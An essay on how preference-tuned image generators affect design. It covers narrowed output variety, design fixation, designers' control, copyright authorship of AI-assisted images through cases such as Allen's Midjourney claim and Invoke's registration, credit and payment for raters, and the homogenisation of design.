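An accurate prediction of how people first respond to a design may still mislead the designer, because their response can change. The American company Herman Miller launched the Aeron office chair in 1994 with a mesh seat and a bare frame, at a time when expensive chairs had thick upholstery. According to Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink* (2005), people in the company's trials came to rate the chair's comfort above 8 out of 10, but they never rated its looks above 6, and early versions got 2 or 3. The Aeron became the best-selling chair in the company's history, and people later rated its looks at 8. A generator tuned on office workers' opinions in 1993 would have designed a chair with a padded seat instead.

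A defender of early responses can cite the Pontiac Aztek, which General Motors launched in 2000. Eastwood recounts that its owners were generally satisfied with everything except its appearance. It sold half as many units as the Buick Rendezvous, a car built on the same platform, and General Motors dropped it in 2005. The Aeron and the Aztek both worked well and struck people as ugly, but only the Aeron recovered. Designers who ignore bad responses because of the Aeron should expect some of their products to fail as the Aztek did.

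That is a good reason for a company with a billion dollars at stake to take a low rating seriously, but a weaker reason to tune a generator towards high ratings. The company can still decide that a low-rated chair is worth the risk, but a designer can't make that decision about a chair the generator never draws.

### A hair on the screen

In 2017 a Chinese shoe company, Kaiwei Ni, ran an Instagram advertisement that showed a trainer with a thin dark line across it, which looked like a hair on the phone's screen. People who tried to brush it off swiped the advertisement and landed in the company's shop, until Instagram took the advertisement down.

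The hair could count as good design by the measure Meta used to train AdLlama. A generator tuned on enough clicks might produce the same trick without anyone intending to deceive. Counting purchases would help, because few people buy shoes after being tricked into visiting a shop. But some misleading designs sell. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US government complaint that its pages had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and had made it hard to cancel. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing. If the complaint was right, those pages did well on clicks, sales and renewals.

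These cases show that the argument's conclusion does not follow from its second step. According to that step, a design succeeds if it has the effect the client pays for. The audience's response then measures how well the design serves the client, but this gives the audience no authority of its own. A client can want a response that the audience would object to if it understood what was happening.

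### Better measures

The natural reply is that the Aeron's early ratings and the swipes on the hair were bad measures. Herman Miller needed to know what people would think after using the chair for a year. Kaiwei Ni could have asked customers whether they had meant to visit the shop, and Amazon could have asked its customers whether they would subscribe again knowing the terms. A model that predicted those responses would favour the Aeron and reject the tricks, and no critic or designer would have to overrule the audience.

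This explanation of what went wrong is persuasive, but it is harder to act on because the better measures are slower and noisier. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a rise in click rate from 3.1% to 3.3% takes about 120,000 views of each version. If one viewer in a thousand buys, detecting the same proportional rise in purchases takes about 4 million views of each. Regret is even harder to measure, since most people never report it. A theatre can and should ask its audience as they leave whether the poster gave them a fair idea of the play, but it won't hear from the people the poster put off.

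The client and designer also have to choose what to measure, and put it in the brief, before anyone can consult the audience's response. The theatre might want a full house this winter or a smaller audience that comes back in spring, and a model can't predict which it should want.

People came to like the Aeron's looks after they had sat in it and seen it, and its many imitations, in other people's offices. In 1993, a model would have had to predict these events to predict that later opinion, and none of them would have happened if Herman Miller had acted on the ratings it had.

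## Designer agency: what control consists of and where it moves

Herman Miller could overrule its early ratings. A designer working with a tuned generator can likewise reject anything it makes, but she can choose only from the posters it generates.

Designer agency consists of several powers, and a designer can lose one while keeping the rest. For the theatre's poster, they are:

- setting the aim, as when she and the director agree that the poster should feel cold and threatening
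- shaping the options, by trying woodcuts and leaving photographs aside
- choosing one of the drafts
- revising it, for instance by moving the title off the actor's face
- refusing, by throwing out every draft or putting the tool away
- answering for the result, which means explaining the poster to the director and taking the blame if it misleads people

A generator that makes forty drafts in a minute gives a designer far more to choose from. But if all forty are glossy portraits, she has lost much of her power to shape the options.

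### Control and the feeling of control

One test of a designer's actual control is whether the poster would have come out differently if she had wanted something different. A slider labelled "mood" that did nothing would fail this test, even if she felt in control while using it. Control is also separate from satisfaction. A designer can love a poster she barely influenced, and most designers have had full control of something that turned out badly.

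Feelings of control also come in several kinds, which *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) measures separately. It defines the sense of agency as feeling in control of one's actions and their outcomes, ownership as feeling that a work is one's own, and authorship as being willing to claim public credit for it. The paper's tool shows users its assumptions before it draws anything. If asked for a picture of a cat's party, it might add a patio, mark the patio as a guess and ask multiple-choice questions. The user can correct the guess, answer the questions or click "You Decide".

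Eight of the researchers' colleagues at Google used the tool for half an hour, then rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The averages were 4.09 for agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. One participant, who had picked from suggested options at every step, felt no ownership of the result and no longer knew whether it was what they had wanted. The study shows that someone can feel in control of a process without feeling that the product is theirs, but it had eight participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that the tool works.

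*Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites an earlier study of writing with AI that had a similar result. People felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but personalisation alone did not have this effect. A generator fitted to a designer's taste might likewise please her without making the poster feel like hers.

Ratings of how people felt can't establish who controlled the result. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) suggests keeping the history of requests, so that researchers can separate what people asked for from what the model introduced and people then accepted, changed or rejected. For the theatre's poster, that history might show that the designer asked for snow and an empty stage, and that the model added the golden light. It would not show the other posters that the model could have made but didn't.

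### Choosing from eight

Those missing posters are the basis of an argument that designers who use tuned generators have less control than they think:

1. A designer's control over a result depends on the options available to her as well as on her freedom to choose among them.
2. Tuning on crowd preferences narrows the options a generator produces.
3. A designer looking at the outputs can't see which options the tuning has removed.
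4. So choosing among a tuned generator's outputs gives her less control than it seems to.

Suppose woodcuts make up 20% of a generator's outputs for the prompt "a poster for a winter play" before tuning and 2% after it. If a designer looks at eight outputs, her chance of seeing at least one woodcut falls from 83% (1 − 0.8⁸) to 15% (1 − 0.98⁸). To get back to 83%, she would have to look at about 88 outputs.

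If a designer picks a woodcut whenever she sees one, woodcuts will fall from 83% of her posters to 15% because she is shown them less often, without any change in her taste. Someone who knew only her choices would think she now liked woodcuts less.

The example assumes that she doesn't ask for a woodcut. If she does, she can still get one as long as the model doesn't override the request, but her control then comes from the request rather than the choice. She mainly loses things she would have liked but hadn't thought of.

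A defender of tuning can also object that many outputs of an untuned generator are unusable. If only a quarter of the woodcuts were good enough to print before tuning, usable woodcuts made up 5% of the outputs, and her chance of seeing at least one in eight outputs was 34%. If every woodcut is usable after tuning, the chance is 15%. This loss is much smaller than the first calculation suggests, and it disappears if only one woodcut in ten was usable before tuning. Whether tuning reduces her options therefore depends on how many unusable outputs it removes as well as how much variety it removes.

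This narrowing can be measured. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned one FLUX generator towards the crowd score HPSv2.1 with four methods. They measured style coverage by requesting pictures in 27 named styles and estimating how much of the range of real paintings the results covered. They measured layout variety by making several pictures from the same request and checking how little the objects' positions overlapped.

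| Version of the generator | Crowd score | Style coverage | Layout variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.563 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.488 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.389 |
| Tuned with SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.580 |
| Tuned with D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 |

The two methods that raised the crowd score most also reduced variety on both measures. SRPO increased variety, but its crowd score ended below the starting point. D²-Align, the researchers' own method, raised the crowd score and kept variety. Before tuning begins, it learns a correction for the reward model's biases, such as its high scores for glossy pictures. It also tuned the generator for 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which may explain part of the difference.

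*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) describes another method that preserves variety. Twenty volunteers compared sets of images from this method and from Flow-GRPO, and found the new method's sets more diverse in 82% of judgements. They preferred the new method for quality in 38% of judgements and Flow-GRPO in 43%. The argument's second premise therefore holds for only some tuning methods, and designers seldom know which method the maker of their product chose.

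Even if a woodcut appears among the eight, she may pass over it. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which they liked most. In the varied sets, which ran from very sparse to very busy, people picked one of the two middle designs 56% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers think people form an impression of the average design in a set and drift towards it. But people may simply like moderately busy posters. Showing the same poster as a middle design in one set and as the sparsest or busiest in another would separate the two explanations.

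Chen and Jiao also report that people chose the middle less often (34% of the time) when the eight posters were similar, and conclude that variety makes people more likely to choose the middle. The comparison is weak because the similar sets had four middle designs and the researchers counted choices of only two. If people chose the other two just as often, the true figure would be 68%.

### Seeing a finished picture too soon

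The outputs can also narrow a designer's own ideas. Researchers have known for decades that people copy features of examples they have seen, which is called design fixation, and image generators can encourage it. *Inkspire* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment in which people designed a chatbot avatar. Those who used an image generator had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who used an image search engine or no aid.

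In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) propose a way that tuning could lead to fixation. If raters favour familiar answers, tuning makes a model's outputs more typical, and those outputs come to mind so readily that they crowd out alternatives the person could have remembered. Trying to think more widely may not help much. De Freitas and colleagues cite evidence that prompting a language model to revise its ideas to be bolder and more distinct makes them more varied, but that the same instructions have almost no effect on people.

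Changing what people see first may work better. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes HAICo, a system that offers a grid of idea cards before it makes a full-size image. The cards draw on distant subjects such as mythology and internet jokes, and users can edit them or write their own. To refine an image, a user types a change, and the system turns it into menus of specific alternatives.

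Twenty-four people without formal design training had one session with HAICo and one with ChatGPT. In each session they made one or more posters on a theme such as spending less time on phones. Both systems used the same underlying models. People explored more ideas with HAICo than with ChatGPT (2.88 on average versus 2.04), and raters found their HAICo posters more novel (3.22 out of 5 versus 2.41). Ratings of the posters' usefulness did not differ significantly. Four of the five raters had taken part in the study themselves, though they didn't know which system had produced which poster.

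This result qualifies the argument about narrowed options. The models were the same, so the generator could produce much of what people missed with ChatGPT, but they needed a different way to get it.

The effect on control was less clear. People needed fewer refinement requests per idea with HAICo (1.56, compared with 2.94) and changed at least one of the suggested settings in about three quarters of refinements. Eleven participants said the menus made refinement easier and more controlled. But four found that the new image didn't always match the options they had selected, so a menu can make people feel more in control of the image than they are. In interviews, two participants said they felt less agency with HAICo because they were curating its ideas, while two others said they felt more.

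In *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation* (Lin, 2026), 32 design students each answered the same brief with and without text and image generators. Three experts rated the AI-assisted ideas higher on four criteria, including how well they framed the problem, but rated the unaided ideas higher on innovation and on the solutions proposed. The tools may therefore help students who want a clearer account of the problem but hinder those who want a new answer.

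None of these experiments compared the same generator with and without preference tuning, so they can't show how much of the fixation comes from the crowd's taste and how much comes from seeing any finished picture early.

### The limits designers have always had

A defender of these tools can reply that something has always narrowed a designer's options. The theatre may be able to afford only two colours of ink, lino can't hold a hairline, and a template fixes where the title goes. *Stimulating or constraining creativity?* notes that searching the internet can also make designs more alike. De Freitas and colleagues describe a similar effect in design contests, where average quality is higher and originality is lower when entrants can see the leading submissions than when they work blind. Designers have done excellent work within such limits, and sometimes because of them.

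The reply shows that a narrower range doesn't by itself take away a designer's agency. It matters more whether she can see the limit and whether she can change it. She can see the two-colour budget and argue for a third colour. She can't change how lino cuts, but after a day with a block she knows what it will do and can plan around it or use something else. She may not be able to see how a generator was tuned and, if she uses the model through a website, may not be able to change the tuning either.

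A hidden limit does the most damage to a designer's ability to refuse restrictions and explain her choices. She can't refuse a restriction she doesn't know about. If the director asks why she never considered a woodcut, she can honestly say only that none came up.

Designers worked within hidden limits before generators, though. A designer's schooling leaves out styles without her noticing, and a photo library ranks its search results by rules she can't inspect. Generators seem to differ only in degree, but the difference is large, because a generator's maker can retune it overnight and make what she has learned about its limits out of date, whereas lino will cut the same way next year. The maker's general description of the tuning won't show her which posters the model leaves out, but giving several models the same plain request might.

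### A score that every advertisement must beat

At one Japanese advertising design company, designers make all the options themselves, and an AI tool's scores limit which ones they may submit. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of the company's designers, and three managers for background, in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*. They use the pseudonym AdScoreAI for the tool.

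AdScoreAI takes an image or video, its text, and details of where the advertisement will run and whom it targets. It returns a single number that predicts the advertisement's performance, based on measures such as clicks and purchases. Its developers trained it on about 100,000 past advertisements and their results. A designer uploads several drafts and compares their scores with that of the best-performing advertisement in the current campaign. A draft that beats that score is a "win", and the basic rule is to keep revising until a draft wins. Designers typically finish about nine designs a day, and normally no other designer reviews the work before it goes to the sales department.

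Designers followed the score most readily when they were short of time, undecided between drafts or designing for people unlike themselves. One argued that a woman in her twenties can't rely on her own reaction to an advertisement for men in their sixties. A high score also gave this designer the confidence to present a bold idea. Others treated the benchmark as a minimum to pass. One of them first tried to beat it by as much as possible, but stopped after seeing that higher scores didn't reliably bring better results.

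One of the most experienced designers resisted the tool most strongly, losing trust in it when a picture of the Earth exploding scored highly in a campaign aimed at women. This designer also objected to high scores for hard-to-read text.

They differed most in how they described their own judgement. One said, "I don't trust my sensitivity," and another considered the tool fairer than designers or sales staff, who have preconceptions about what is in fashion. Several relied on AdScoreAI for effectiveness and on themselves for visual quality. The experienced designer rejected that division, arguing that an advertisement that bores its maker won't interest anyone else.

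Under the rule, designers did much less of the choosing themselves, and part of their aim became beating a score. They could still revise, but they had to guess what to change because the score came without reasons, whereas a client who turns down a draft can usually say what is wrong with it. Designers could justify their work more easily, since they could point to an image's winning score when asked why they had used it. Some worried about this convenience, and one felt that the tool was doing part of the thinking designers ought to do.

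Ten of the 12 designers complained about making small adjustments just to beat the benchmark's score. Some of those wins may reflect only the model's errors. Suppose a draft is exactly as good as the benchmark, and each trivial variation has a one-in-five chance of scoring higher by error. After ten variations, the chance that at least one has scored higher is 89%. One designer observed that nearly everything they submitted beat the benchmark's score, but some of it performed no better once it ran.

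The interviews probably understate the discontent. Most of the researchers, including both interviewers, worked for the parent company that built AdScoreAI, and designers who couldn't bear the system may already have left. Some of what the designers lost was also due to how the company used the model's score, which it could have offered as advice.

### Two people and one generator

One designer who used AdScoreAI no longer needed to ask colleagues what they thought of a draft. In *When Teams Embrace AI*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied a setup that encouraged such conversations. Eighteen students and recent graduates, most with a background in design or dance, worked in pairs on a stage design inspired by Dylan Thomas's poem "Do Not Go Gentle into That Good Night". Each pair had two hours with Midjourney and could also use ChatGPT.

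Partners helped each other set the aim. Four pairs began by working out a plot, and the other five began with a theme, a style or a central image. When one pair couldn't agree, they had ChatGPT write up each person's idea, compared the results and settled on a direction. In another pair, one participant was ready to dismiss a set of images until her partner explained what she saw in the first image. AdScoreAI's users received no such explanations.

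Revising was harder, even with two people. One pair wanted a rock-and-roll feel and asked for "rock", which produced stones. They then tried "rock music" and got guitars. They could reject the pictures, but that didn't get them the style they wanted, so they gave up on the idea and changed their aim to suit the tool.

The generator gave another pair a broken moon that they hadn't asked for, and they liked it and put it in their final selection. They still seem to have had control, because they judged that the moon suited the scene and could have thrown it out.

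Han and colleagues had no comparison group working alone, so they can't say how much of this was due to having a partner. The participants were also new to generators, and their version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. Misreadings like the one with "rock" are probably rarer now. A better model wouldn't necessarily fix another problem, which one participant described as paying too much attention to the tool and talking too little about the creative content.

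### Interfaces that give control back

Designers of these tools have proposed many ways to return control to users, and each restores a different part of it.

| Interface | Power it mainly restores | What still limits the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before the first image | Setting the aim | The model writes the suggested answers |
| Idea cards | Shaping the options | Most of the ideas come from the model |
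| Style references and moodboards | Shaping the options | The generator may not be able to reach the style |
| Sliders | Revising | She can move only in the directions provided |
| Edits to a selected region | Revising | The same generator fills the region |
| Direct editing by hand | Revising, and refusing part of an output | It takes skill and time |
| A record of requests and changes | Answering for the result | It doesn't change the design |

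Sliders suit a designer who is nearly happy with a draft. *SliderEdit++* (2026) demonstrates sliders that gradually change a poster's visual theme while keeping its content and layout, so the designer can stop halfway between two looks. But people who tried the sliders in *LatentGandr* (2026) found them harder to understand when one slider changed several features at once. One participant would have preferred to choose a starting point from a map of possible images and then fine-tune it with sliders.

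A slider also can't help with a quality that nobody thought to include. Choi and colleagues object that tools for exploring along set dimensions cover the gaps designers know about but miss the ones they don't. Designers can come across something unexpected through idea cards or a colleague.

References help when a designer can recognise a style but can't describe it. One of Wang and Pushkarna's participants felt that working only in words meant "yielding most creative styling choices to the model". A scan of an old woodcut would show the roughness a designer wants better than the word "rough" does. But the scan may not be enough if tuning has made the generator as likely to remove roughness as the two models that Guo and colleagues asked to edit harsh pictures.

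Direct editing is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on what the generator can make. The theatre's designer can cut a figure in lino, scan it and place it over a generated background. Apple collected sketches and edits to train a model, but a designer can also sketch and edit in the same way to change a single poster. Three participants in Wen and colleagues' study wanted to work on the image directly as well as through menus.

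The company's rule had removed the AdScoreAI designers' power to refuse, so no change to the interface would have restored it. The company could let them occasionally submit a losing design with a written reason. This would also provide evidence of how often designers who believed in losing drafts were right, which nobody can find out if those drafts never run.

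## Authorship: who made the design

The designer responsible for the theatre's poster will usually put her name on it. Her name can record legal authorship, which determines who first owns the copyright and can stop others from copying the poster. It can also record professional credit, as in a portfolio or prize list, or express her own sense that the work is hers.

Suppose a designer on a theatre's staff draws a poster by hand, following the director's orders about every detail. American law treats the theatre as the author because she drew the poster as part of her job. A design annual credits her by name. She may still feel that the poster is really the director's. All three views of who made it can be right because they matter for different purposes. Legal authorship determines who can sue, the printed credit influences whom other clients will want to hire, and her own view affects what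 she is proud of.

If she uses a generator, parts of the poster may have no legal author at all.

### Why a prompt is not enough

American copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. If two illustrators draw "a lonely king on a frozen stage" differently, each owns only her own drawing. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies this rule to generators and concludes that, with current tools, prompts alone don't give users enough control to count as authors of the output, because a prompt conveys ideas and the system determines how to express them.

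As a demonstration, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and specified the fog, the lighting and the framing. The image left out some of what the prompt requested, including highly detailed wood. Gemini also supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, and gave it a human hand to hold the paper. Entering the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

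In the Office's view, revising a prompt hundreds of times makes no difference, because effort isn't a basis for copyright and each revision produces another image without giving the user more control over the result. Many systems also rewrite prompts before generating an image, which leaves users with even less control. By the same reasoning, a look that comes from tuning is part of what the user didn't determine.

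The Office drew on older disputes about commissioned work. In one, a man gave a printer exact instructions for a collection of maps, and the court held that he was the author because the printer's work was mechanical. In another, an organisation conceived a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but the courts held that this did not make it an author. Today's generators fill in far too much for their work to count as mechanical in the way the printer's did. The Office allows that its conclusion might change if a future system followed instructions closely enough.

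A user can still be the author of part of the result in several ways:

- Her own work can remain visible in it. The artist Kris Kashtanova fed a drawing of a masklike face and roses into a generator, which made it look three-dimensional. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that people could still see, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. It refused another applicant, whose photograph was no longer clearly visible after an AI tool had redone it in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.
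- She can select and arrange generated material creatively. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* has copyright in its text and in the choice and layout of its pictures, but not in the individual Midjourney images. Arranging only two or three elements is generally too little.
- She can modify the output, as long as her changes are creative enough by themselves.

If the theatre's designer cuts a figure in lino and places it over a generated background, she has copyright in the figure. A rival theatre could still copy the background for its own poster.

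### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen won first prize in a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he had entered as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The judges later said they hadn't known Midjourney was an AI tool but would have given him the prize anyway. The US Copyright Office refused to register the image.

The U.S. Copyright Office's court brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes how Allen made the picture. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned four images. He chose one, asked for variations on it and accepted one of those. He then retouched it in Photoshop and used software to increase its resolution. His application didn't mention AI, but the Office learned from news coverage that he had used it.

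The Office agreed that Allen's retouching had added some creative work of his own, and offered to consider registering that work if he excluded what Midjourney had made. He declined, the Office refused to register the picture as a whole, and he sued in 2024. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his argument that nobody could call the picture "garden variety" because it had won a state competition. The Office replies that it never questioned the picture's originality, only whether Allen made it.

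According to the brief, nothing in the record shows that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last. This understates Allen's part, because he could use the earlier results to write a better prompt each time, even if Midjourney didn't use them. But he refused to show the Office his prompts, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick, so nobody can check how closely the picture followed them. The Office argues that even a very detailed prompt would have left major elements to Midjourney. That is probably right for the model he used, since its instructions recommended short prompts and warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

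The court may not decide how much a user's prompts can ever contribute, because it could uphold the refusal simply on the ground that Midjourney made more than a trivial part of the picture. According to the brief, the case also does not concern models released since early 2025, which let people edit an image step by step in plain English. The two sides have finished their written arguments, and the law firm McBrayer expected a decision between April and September 2026. The case was still pending on May 28, when Faegre Drinker published *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

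People often mention Allen's case together with *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain* recounts that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author of a picture and himself only as its owner. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that an author must be human, and the case ended on March 2, 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Allen says that he is the author himself, so the ruling against Thaler doesn't decide his claim.

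### Ten minutes and a slice of cheese

On January 30, 2025, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image of a surreal face with spaghetti for hair and a slice of cheese melting on its head. Kent Keirsey made it with software from Invoke, the company he runs. Invoke wanted to find out how little human work the Office would accept. Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) describes how Keirsey chose one of three images that a model had generated from a prompt. He then edited it more than 35 times in about ten minutes using inpainting, which regenerates a selected region and keeps the rest. These edits added the cheese, a third eye, an upper body and some internal organs.

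The Office had first refused the application, but reversed its decision after Invoke sent more evidence, including a video of Keirsey at work. Invoke claimed only the selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated parts. Keirsey made the choices, but Invoke is the legal author because it is his employer.

Invoke's ten minutes of inpainting succeeded where Allen's 624 prompts failed, but Allen hadn't limited his claim as Invoke had. The government said in its brief that he could probably have registered his work on those terms too. Winshel (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, observes that Invoke's finished picture doesn't differ markedly from the first output, and infers that the bar for arrangement is fairly low. He also notes that courts will test the strength of such a copyright only when an owner sues for copying.

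The law professor Edward Lee welcomed the registration but rejects the Office's distinction between prompting and inpainting. In *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), he points out that inpainting uses prompts too, and argues that any minimally creative selection or arrangement should count, however the user makes it. He is right that the difference is one of degree. A prompt can also ask for cheese on top of a head, but marking the region fixes where the cheese goes and keeps the rest of the image as it was, whereas a new prompt may produce a different head.

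### A picture in Beijing and a chair in Zhangjiagang

Courts in China have been more willing to treat a user's choices as authorship. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that Li was the author of an image he had made with Stable Diffusion. According to the US Copyright Office's summary, the court found that Li's selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments made the image a product of his own intellectual effort and personal expression. The US Office would regard most of that as leaving the result to chance. Japanese guidelines also list the number of attempts and the user's selection among outputs as factors to consider.

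A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, reached the opposite result in a case about a chair design. A user named Feng had generated pictures of a translucent, butterfly-shaped child's chair and posted them online, and a company later sold similar chairs. Feng couldn't reproduce the pictures or supply original records of how they were made. The court therefore found no proof that Feng's own choices had shaped features such as composition, proportions and colours, and denied the pictures copyright.

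The two decisions are compatible. Both courts asked whether the user had made personal choices that show in the picture, and Li could demonstrate his while Feng could not. Neither decision binds other Chinese courts, so a third court could require more from the user. A designer who wants to claim authorship in either country has good reason to save her drafts.

### Selecting as a way of making

Allen's supporters have an argument that goes beyond copyright:

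1. People make a picture if their judgement determines how it looks.
2. Photographers and art directors can do this without drawing anything.
3. Someone who chooses among generated images also determines how the final picture looks.
4. So selecting can be a way of making.

Allen compares using AI to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In 1884 a defendant told the US Supreme Court that a photograph was only the product of a machine. The Court disagreed, because the photographer Napoleon Sarony had posed his sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. He made these choices before the exposure, and they show in the result. A photographer may also take 300 frames and print only one, but she made all 300. A picture editor who chooses the best frame from a photographer's contact sheet does skilled work and is credited for it, but as the editor rather than the photographer.

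The main objection to the argument is that a selector adopts what others have shaped. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Copyright Office that he might walk into a gallery wanting a painting of an elephant at sunset and find exactly that, without becoming the painter. In reply, Allen relies on a 1951 ruling about engravers, in which the court remarked that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, he could adopt the accident as his own. The government answers that the slip came from the engraver's own hand, whereas Allen wants to adopt something Midjourney produced. Allen concedes that picking up one shell on a beach may not make it his.

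Art direction is a better comparison than photography, because an art director works through instructions and approval. The profession credits her for this, often alongside the photographer and the illustrator, but the illustrator would normally be the legal author of a drawing she commissioned. When a generator replaces the illustrator, the art director's contribution stays the same, but there is no one to credit as illustrator. "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney" was a fairly honest credit, at least for readers who knew what Midjourney was.

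How much a selector contributes also depends on whether her choices build on each other. At four images a time, 624 prompts produce 2,496 images, and twelve yes-or-no answers are enough to single out any one of them. If a designer instead picks one image from four, has the generator make four variations of it, and picks again, for ten rounds, she sees only 40 images. But she could have taken about a million different routes (4¹⁰), and the final picture depends on all ten choices. Rose breeders work in a similar way, and people reasonably say that they created their roses even though they didn't design the petals.

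The argument is strongest for this kind of iteration if the variations differ in ways that matter to the designer, but tuning may prevent such differences.

### How people assign credit

*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers about writing with a human or AI partner. They consistently gave the AI less credit than the human for equivalent contributions. The credit also depended on the type and amount of the contribution and on who had taken the initiative. Respondents thought it important to disclose that AI had taken part.

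People don't always follow that principle with their own work. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, found that people who had a language model write for them didn't consider themselves the owners of the text, yet tended not to name the AI as an author when they published it. A designer might do the same with a poster, though neither study tested images.

The way a system is described can also shift credit. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described the same kind of system either as a tool or as an agent that creates. When they called it an agent, people gave less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had built it. A company that advertises its generator as creative may therefore be taking some credit from its customers.

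### What the raters can claim

The people whose votes tuned the model also influenced the poster, but none of these ways of dividing credit includes them. They have almost no case for authorship, because if giving detailed directions for a sculpture doesn't make someone its author, voting on a different picture a year earlier doesn't either. Professional credit also fits them badly, since it comes with responsibility for the work, and they had never heard of the play. The documentation of the dataset or model is a better place to acknowledge them.

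Raters have a claim to payment whether or not they are authors, because judging images is work and companies profit from it. The TASTE researchers paid their designers, while visitors to Pick-a-Pic got free images. Paying raters for their time would be fairer than paying them by how much their votes improve the model, because later votes can improve it much less for the same work. As Ban and colleagues' dataset grew from 10,000 votes to 100,000, each added vote improved the generator about 120 times as much, on average, as each vote added after that.

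Consent matters even when the work is trivial. Someone who votes in a photography contest agrees to help choose a winner, not to train a product. The LAION predictor used contest votes that researchers had collected without asking the voters. A defender could fairly argue against compensation on the grounds that using one vote among millions harms nobody, but that doesn't explain why the maker couldn't ask. Asking before training also matters because deleting a vote from a dataset is much easier than removing its effect from a finished model.

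Artists whose pictures went into the training data have a different complaint: that a company copied their work or that its model produces imitations. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney for copyright infringement, and Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that in August 2026 they were opposing its attempt to narrow the suit. A month earlier, a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claims over book covers that he said the publisher Hachette had made with AI from his art. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that he had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his work. Raters can't bring this kind of claim, because a vote contains no picture to copy. Paying raters well would not resolve the artists' complaint.

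Some raters contribute more than votes. The Apple designers who redrew faulty screens supplied original work, which is much closer to an illustrator's contribution than a click is, though as employees they would normally have no copyright in it. Midjourney's shareable profiles raise the question of authorship on a smaller scale. If the theatre's designer builds a season of posters on a friend's profile, she is borrowing one person's taste, and she could ask first and thank the friend in the programme.

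## Many designers, one score: sameness and borrowed standards

If every theatre's designer worked from the same friend's profile, their posters might come to look alike, and the designers might begin to judge posters by the friend's taste instead of their own. Critics of generators often treat these two harms as one, but either can occur without the other. Australian cigarette packets look alike because the law requires it, and their designers don't have to like the drab brown colour. Conversely, ten designers who each tried to raise a different client's score could produce very different advertisements without any of them asking what she thought of her own.

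### Counting different designs

To measure variety, researchers usually have a vision model turn each design into a list of numbers and then calculate how similar each pair of lists is. A similarity of 1 means the lists match, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The average over all pairs is a simple summary but hard to picture, so some researchers use the Vendi score, which converts the similarities into an effective number of designs. One version is:

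effective number = 1 / (average squared similarity, counting each design's match with itself)

Comparing each of four posters with all four gives 16 comparisons. If the posters have nothing in common, only the four comparisons of a poster with itself count, so the average is 4/16 and the effective number is 4. If two of the posters are identical, the average rises to 6/16 and the effective number falls to about 2.7. If all four are identical, the effective number is 1.

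A high variety score isn't always a good sign. Choi and colleagues warn that random pictures that ignored the brief would also score high on the measure they use. Measures can also disagree, because a set of designs can become more alike in layout while becoming more varied in colour.

### The web before generators

Web pages were becoming more alike well before people could generate them from a text prompt. In *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (2021), Goree, Crandall and colleagues analysed 227,802 archived images of web pages from 2003 to 2019. They compared pages by colour, by layout and with a neural network trained to tell companies' sites apart. The layout measure estimates how much one page's arrangement of boxes would have to change to match another's.

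The home pages of 100 large companies became more varied until 2007 and then grew more alike. The average difference in layout shrank by 44% between 2010 and 2019, and in colour by 32% between 2008 and 2019. Layouts also converged in two other collections, of popular sites and award nominees, but colours there became more varied.

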